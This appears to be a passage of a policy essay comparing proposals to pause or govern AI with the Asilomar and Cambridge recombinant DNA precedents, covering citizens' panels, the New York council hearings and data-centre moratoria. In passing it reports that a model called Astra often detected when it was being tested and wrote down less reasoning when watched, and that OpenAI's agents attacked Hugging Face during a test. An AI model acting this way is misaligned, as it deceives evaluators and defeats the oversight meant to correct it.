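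Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that in 2026 OpenAI found its new model Astra extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. She calls the pause expensive and admirable. It shows that one company can stop one project for a short time, which nobody had managed to bring about in 2023. She thinks such restraint is unlikely to last, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to release something better and win customers, investors and staff. Each company might therefore prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's own safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

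Amodei's proposal improves on the 1974 moratorium in one respect, because evaluators with access to the training process could check whether the companies that admit them are keeping to a pause. Nobody inspected the biologists' laboratories, but a pause among companies needs inspection from inside because they can profit from work they keep secret.

### What a pause would cost

The 1974 moratorium disrupted biologists' work fairly little because it lasted only months and covered two types of experiment. People who expect an AI pause to cause equally little disruption are assuming that it would be just as short and narrow.

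A pause could be fairly narrow. The one proposed in the 2023 letter would have left existing systems alone, and Rodriguez likewise argues that during a slowdown now, people could keep using today's models, and that researchers have barely begun to explore what these can do for medicine and science. The Mint columnist replies that AI speeds up other sciences, including the biology and immunology that revealed the danger of mirror life, so a broad pause would slow them too. The disagreement is about how much better the next models would be at such work. If they would be much better, a patient with an untreatable disease has the same complaint against a pause as against a long ban on recombinant DNA.

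A pause could hurt a company without hurting the public. If Anthropic stopped for three months and its customers moved to a rival, Anthropic would lose a great deal, but the customers would still have a good model. The loss of market share is therefore a reason to expect a company to refuse to pause, but a poor reason to think the public would suffer if it did. The Berg letter limited the loss to each laboratory by asking all of them to stop at once, so that those that complied did not fall behind one another.

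The length of a pause is much harder to predict for AI. The biologists could resume quickly because weakened bacteria gave them a plausible remedy, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Rodriguez reports that researchers found Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Two of the main methods for checking whether a model is safe, testing its behaviour and reading its reasoning, had thus become less reliable.

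A pause that lasts until developers can show their systems are safe might go on for years. A pause with a fixed end, like the six months proposed in 2023, would impose a known delay but might end with the main question unanswered. NIH handled a similar uncertainty by allowing low-risk work and holding back the rest until better containment existed. AI developers could try something similar, but they would first need a way to identify low-risk systems. The biologists could at least start from existing knowledge of the organism whose DNA they were using.

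### Who sets the terms for resuming

OpenAI itself decided what was sufficient to end its pause. According to Rodriguez, the outside testers told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The decision may have been defensible, since safety often cannot be proven and the biologists could not prove it either. But OpenAI stood to gain from the release, and it also decided how much doubt was acceptable on behalf of everyone the model might affect.

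Amodei's second step would spread that decision across several companies, which would remove the incentive to go first. The people who build the systems also know the most about them. The Irish Times raises the obvious suspicions that the companies want to slow a ruinously costly race, form a comfortable cartel or head off outside regulation. The biologists also hoped to avoid legislation, as Berg later admitted, and their fear of it probably made their rules stricter. The same fear might do some good in AI, but only while a legislature seemed likely to act.

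The commercial stakes are much larger in AI than they were in recombinant DNA at the time of Asilomar. In 1975 the gene-cloning patent was still an application of uncertain value, whereas leading AI companies were already worth tens of billions of dollars in 2023. Blue and Hogan report that participants who returned to Asilomar in 2000 thought the original model no longer suited even biology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. They also quote Berg, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for publicly funded scientists to work out the rules with the public. Corporate scientists have dominated AI for some time, so by Berg's standard it is already too late to do this for AI.

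A public agency, NIH, was also ready to take over the rules from Berg's group, and it then tightened them. The historian Susan Wright argues, in an email reprinted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, that the conference served to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. If she is right, the biologists had somewhat less power than people now ascribe to them. An AI company that cites Asilomar as a reason to let developers write the rules leaves out NIH's role.

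Blue and Hogan object to the whole approach, building on Hurlbut's argument that Asilomar set a bad pattern for democracy. They say the Future of Life Institute used Asilomar's name to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading priority, and so drew attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. They also say the institute left out the public and well-known critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, and strengthened AI companies' control over regulation.

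The criticism about participation is the strongest. The institute published the talks and the principles, but people outside the invited group had no chance to shape the agenda, just as in 1975. Blue and Hogan also give a good example of how little such principles can bind a company. Google dismissed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who researched the ethics of AI there.

The other two charges are easier to answer. People don't have to care about the distant future to worry about a system that might kill people alive today, and after the Hugging Face incident the danger was no longer purely speculative. Sun describes how the political left, which had long distrusted AI safety researchers, began to take the risk seriously in 2026. That suggests people can worry about present and future harms at once. Blue and Hogan also describe the 2017 organisers as having financial interests in AI development.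 This is true of Musk and some others, but the institute later asked the companies to stop, which seems contrary to the companies' interests. The 2023 letter also says that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the companies will not agree to one.

A defender can therefore say that the best-known AI appeal never claimed a right for developers to set the terms. That defense does not cover Amodei's second step, in which the companies would set the terms together, unless a government approves the limits and can enforce them. The evaluators he proposes could tell such a government what the companies were doing. But a company that lets evaluators in by choice can also ask them to leave, whereas a university could escape NIH's rules only by giving up NIH's money.

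## How Cambridge is invoked for public decisions about AI

People who do not want AI developers to set their own terms tend to cite Cambridge instead of Asilomar. In July 2026, fifty years after the city's hearings, Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, argued in the Observer (2026) that AI needs what Cambridge had, "deliberation close to the ground". According to MIT's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), the essay came out of a symposium he organised in June with Robin Scheffler, the historian of Cambridge's biotechnology industry, and Luis Campos, who helped convene the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar. A play restaging the 1976 debate opened at the same time.

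Gorman thinks people arguing about AI have accepted a false choice between reckless speed and prohibition. Cambridge avoided that choice, he says, by asking residents to weigh the evidence and live with the result. He wants citizens' assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries, because he thinks the people who built a technology should not be the only ones deciding how to govern it.

Other writers have used Cambridge in a similar way. Campos published an essay in *Science* on the 1976 hearing, and Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* quotes him saying that people who hear the story now "might have AI going through their heads". In *מי מחליט מה מותר למדענים לעשות?* (2026) ("Who decides what scientists are allowed to do?"), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, Avi Blizovsky writes that the dispute produced a model in which innovation, safety and democracy need not conflict, and he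 draws lessons from it for gene editing and AI. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses nuclear weapons and polygraph tests as well as biotechnology, and concludes that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough" to earn the public's trust.

### Checking the essay against the record

Gorman is broadly right that a frightened city gave the question to residents, who studied it for months and let the research go ahead with safeguards. Most of his errors make the precedent look stronger than it was.

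Gorman describes the board as ordinary citizens, "not specialists", and mentions the nurse, the nun, the engineer and the former mayor. All four served, but the City of Cambridge's list of appointments also includes two physicians, one board certified in infectious diseases. An AI panel recruited from his description would have less relevant knowledge than the Cambridge board had. He also writes that the members "decided", but they only advised the city council, which made the decision.

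Although the board did not stop the research, the council had already paused the P3 experiments for about seven months. Without that pause, the board would have been studying work already under way.

Gorman finds the board's safeguards strikingly similar to the Asilomar scientists' recommendations, but the safeguards were closer to NIH's stricter Guidelines, which the board had used as its starting point.

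His claim that the board weighed "an existential risk" matters most for AI, because some critics of the AI companies now talk about human extinction. But the city had asked the board about public health in Cambridge. The board showed that residents can assess a possible outbreak from a local laboratory, which is a much smaller question than human extinction.

He also says that biotechnology companies came to Cambridge because they knew the rules, but the evidence supports only the claim that the rules did not drive them away. Residents' claim to a say did not depend on whether an industry followed.

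### Citizens' panels on AI

Gorman offers Ireland and Taiwan as models. In Ireland, a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and an assembly of 99 citizens under a judge recommended allowing abortion. Voters approved these changes in referendums in 2015 and 2018, respectively. As in Cambridge, a panel studied the question and a body with more authority decided it.

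Several organisations have tried panels on AI, or on problems that AI makes worse.

| Panel | Members | Time | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people chosen by lottery | Four days | How to govern AI | Seven recommendations; nobody had to act on them |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, United States, 2023 | About 1,000 people, sampled to resemble the population | Votes cast online | What rules a chatbot should follow | An experimental model; the company could ignore the answers |
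| Panel for Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lottery | Three weekends | What Europe should do about AI | A report to the government, which did not have to follow it |
| Taiwan's assembly on online information, 2024 | About 450 people, recruited through 200,000 random text messages | One day online | How to curb fraud and falsehood online | Advice to the government; parliament passed a related law |

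The British panel followed public events held around the government's AI Safety Summit, but the summit itself admitted only invited guests. Belgium's panel had much more time, but European negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, about two months before the panel first met. Anthropic's experiment was closer to a survey, because participants voted on short statements without hearing witnesses.

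Taiwan's assembly had the clearest effect. Its members supported holding online platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked likenesses of famous people. In July 2024 parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. The law might have passed without the assembly, since hardly anyone defends fraud. The harm was also familiar, and companies that wanted to sell advertising in Taiwan had to comply.

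None of these panels considered whether a developer could train or release a particular system, which would be the closest equivalent to the question about P3 laboratories.

Informal discussion is easier to find. The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (2026) describes senior citizens in Oakland, California, discussing their worries about AI with students, much as Gorman imagines. One 81-year-old resident reasonably wanted help removing Google's assistant from her devices, but an event like this can only give her advice.

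### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026 all 51 members of the New York City Council met to question AI companies. BetaNYC, the civic technology group that published the transcript, counted 106 speakers in just over ten hours (*NYC Council hearing transcripts*, 2026). The company witnesses listed in Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) included the head of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke. One of them, Jacob Coxon, told the council that AI "could end in human extinction" (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

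Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the New York City Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, then sent representatives on 16 October after the city threatened to go to court. The council could force the company to attend, a power the Cambridge board lacked, but it had more trouble getting satisfactory answers. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, called SpaceXAI's testimony "simply unacceptable" in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

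At the first hearing Menin complained that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic. Asking for an estimate was more reasonable than Alfred Vellucci's demand for a 100 per cent guarantee in 1976. But Harvard's biologists could not have given a reliable number either, so the companies' failure is a reason for caution and does not by itself justify a ban. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected Public Advocate, more shrewdly asked the companies which single guardrail they would resist most, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). Like David Clem in Cambridge, he was asking about the companies' interests, which a layman can judge.

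New York's hearing resembled the Cambridge council's two evenings in the summer of 1976. Unlike Cambridge, though, New York has so far not gone on to appoint residents to spend a hundred hours on the evidence, or paused anything while they do it.

The council did have ten bills to consider. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, one would bar companies from selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless an outside party had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $25,000. Others would protect whistleblowers and let people sue over harm from foreseeable misuse. All ten were still pending in mid-October.

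The laws the council has passed deal with more ordinary problems. In November 2025 it set standards for the city's own use of AI (New York City Council, 2025), a subject plainly within its powers. A year later it voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

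### What Cambridge had in 1976

Governments that host AI developers have some of the advantages Cambridge had in regulating recombinant DNA, but none has all of them. Cambridge could close a laboratory, name the organism it feared, and copy a long set of federal rules. The two universities it dealt with also could not move.

| | Cambridge, 1976 | San Francisco | California | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
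| A site it can refuse | P3 laboratories | New data centres | Data centres, through state law | Any, if Congress acts |
| A named hazard | Altered *E. coli* escaping | Pollution, and strain on power and water | Catastrophic risk, which state law defines | None in binding rules for developers |
| Developers within its limits | Harvard and MIT | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, Google and Meta | All the leading American companies |
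| Rules to build on | NIH Guidelines | State law, which bars it from adding its own | A 2025 law on transparency | A voluntary accord |

San Francisco most closely resembles Cambridge because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, but it cannot regulate them with an ordinance like Cambridge's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The act also overrides any city rule adopted in 2025 or later on how these developers manage such risks. Congress never passed a law overriding Cambridge's ordinance.

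States have more room to act. In October 2026 the California senator Josh Becker proposed requiring developers to spend a set share of their research on safety and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). He held a two-day forum on the subject with AI experts. A state that wanted to copy Cambridge could put the same questions to a panel of residents and have the legislature vote on the panel's advice.

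The biggest difference may be that an AI panel would have no detailed rules to start from. The Cambridge board could take NIH's rules and tighten a few of them, whereas an AI panel would have to write most of its own or borrow from abroad. The national accord that the companies signed in September runs to 308 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). It calls for developers to follow safety protocols and monitor themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised a related problem with New York's council, objecting that several bills would require companies to meet standards nobody had yet written (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber represents businesses and has an interest in fewer rules, but it is right that a company cannot comply with an unwritten standard.

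New York is trying a different approach, setting conditions on access to its customers. A company that wants to sell to the city's 8.5 million people may find it simplest to meet the city's terms everywhere. But the rule would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running, so a condition on sales in New York would not have prevented the attack.

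### Data centres as a local lever

Cities have power over buildings, including the very large ones that AI developers need. On 6 October 2026, San Francisco's supervisors paused new data centres for 45 days (Newman, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors pass 45-day data-center moratorium*). On 17 November they extended the pause by ten months and fifteen days (Newman, 2026, *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months*). Oakland also passed a 45-day pause on 6 October. Alhambra and Monterey Park have banned new data centres permanently, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *金山新建資料中心禁令延長至1年 對AI產業嚴厲打擊*.

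These pauses resemble Cambridge's in form. A council stops construction, orders a study and promises to decide later. San Francisco starts with less information because it does not know how many data centres it already has. World Journal reports that the planning department's study found gaps in the city's knowledge of existing sites and did not recommend whether to allow more.

The supervisors' reasons were local. According to KTVU's *San Francisco approves, other cities consider bans and reviews*, they found an immediate threat to public health, safety and welfare, and asked for studies of energy, water, air quality, land use and effects on the community. Some protesters want more. *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact Report* (Maxwell, 2026) includes a photograph of a "Stop Data Centers" sign at an October march to OpenAI's headquarters, whose organisers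 wanted a freeze on AI development.

In 1976 the people nearest the P3 laboratories were the most likely to catch whatever escaped, which gave Cambridge its claim to decide. People who live beside a data centre breathe the exhaust of its generators, but a system trained there is no more likely to harm them than someone in Ohio. If their city refuses the building, the developer can train the same system elsewhere. The San Francisco projects were also small. *Сан-Франциско — родина ИИ — запретил новые дата-центры* (2026), a Russian report, gives one site's proposed expansion as 9 to 36 megawatts and the other project as 49.5, while the largest AI sites draw hundreds.

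Refusals could still slow AI if enough places made them. The same report describes Denmark's grid operator halting new connections when it had requests for about 60 gigawatts, though the country's peak demand is 7 gigawatts. But a shortage of power or land delays both a hospital's computing and a dangerous training run, and developers can get past it without showing that their systems are safe. NIH's containment levels at least depended on the type of experiment.

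Host cities have interests too. Santa Clara, south of San Francisco, has 56 data centres and collects about $35 million a year in taxes from them, KTVU reports. A council with that much income at stake is not neutral, though it answers to the people who live with the noise and the electricity bills.

### Objections to lay panels on AI

The Cambridge board took about five months to report. David Robinson, who recently left a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". At that pace, newer models would replace the one a panel was studying before it could report. But the Cambridge board recommended standing rules and a permanent committee to apply them, rather than approving experiments one at a time. An AI panel could likewise say how much evidence of safety residents want before a release, which should change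 more slowly than the models do. Robinson was arguing for binding law. The disputed experiments in Cambridge stopped while the board met, but no government has stopped an AI company's work to give a panel time.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. The board's members toured laboratories and heard from scientists who expected to publish their results, but AI companies guard their methods from competitors, and publishing how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. A panel could hear some evidence in private, as juries sometimes do, and independent evaluators working inside the companies could brief it. Other residents could not then check the panel's reasoning, so it would have to publish as much as it safely could.

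If everyone affected by a risk should have influence over it, a city has a weaker claim to accept that risk by itself when the harm could cross borders. A New York panel could not speak for people in Lagos or bind a developer in China. Neither could a committee of American executives, so this objection supports national or international panels more than it supports leaving the decision to developers. A city can also refuse a risk without speaking for anyone else. Business writers object to city-level rules on practical grounds. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) warns that a municipal permit system for AI tools would hit start-ups hardest, which seems likely, since a large company can afford lawyers in every city. New York could address much of this by exempting small developers and low-risk tools.

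Developers can also influence a panel that is judging them, because they have most of the technical knowledge and can pay for polished witnesses. Anthropic helped to run one of the panels that have already met. Campaigners could influence a panel too, by packing a meeting with people who already want a ban. Choosing members by lottery, paying them and hearing experts opposed to each side would help with both problems. Whoever writes the question keeps a great deal of power, as James Sullivan did when he asked his board only about public health in the city. Organisers can give members some of that power, as in Ireland, where parliament gave the convention a list of topics and members were free to add two of their own.
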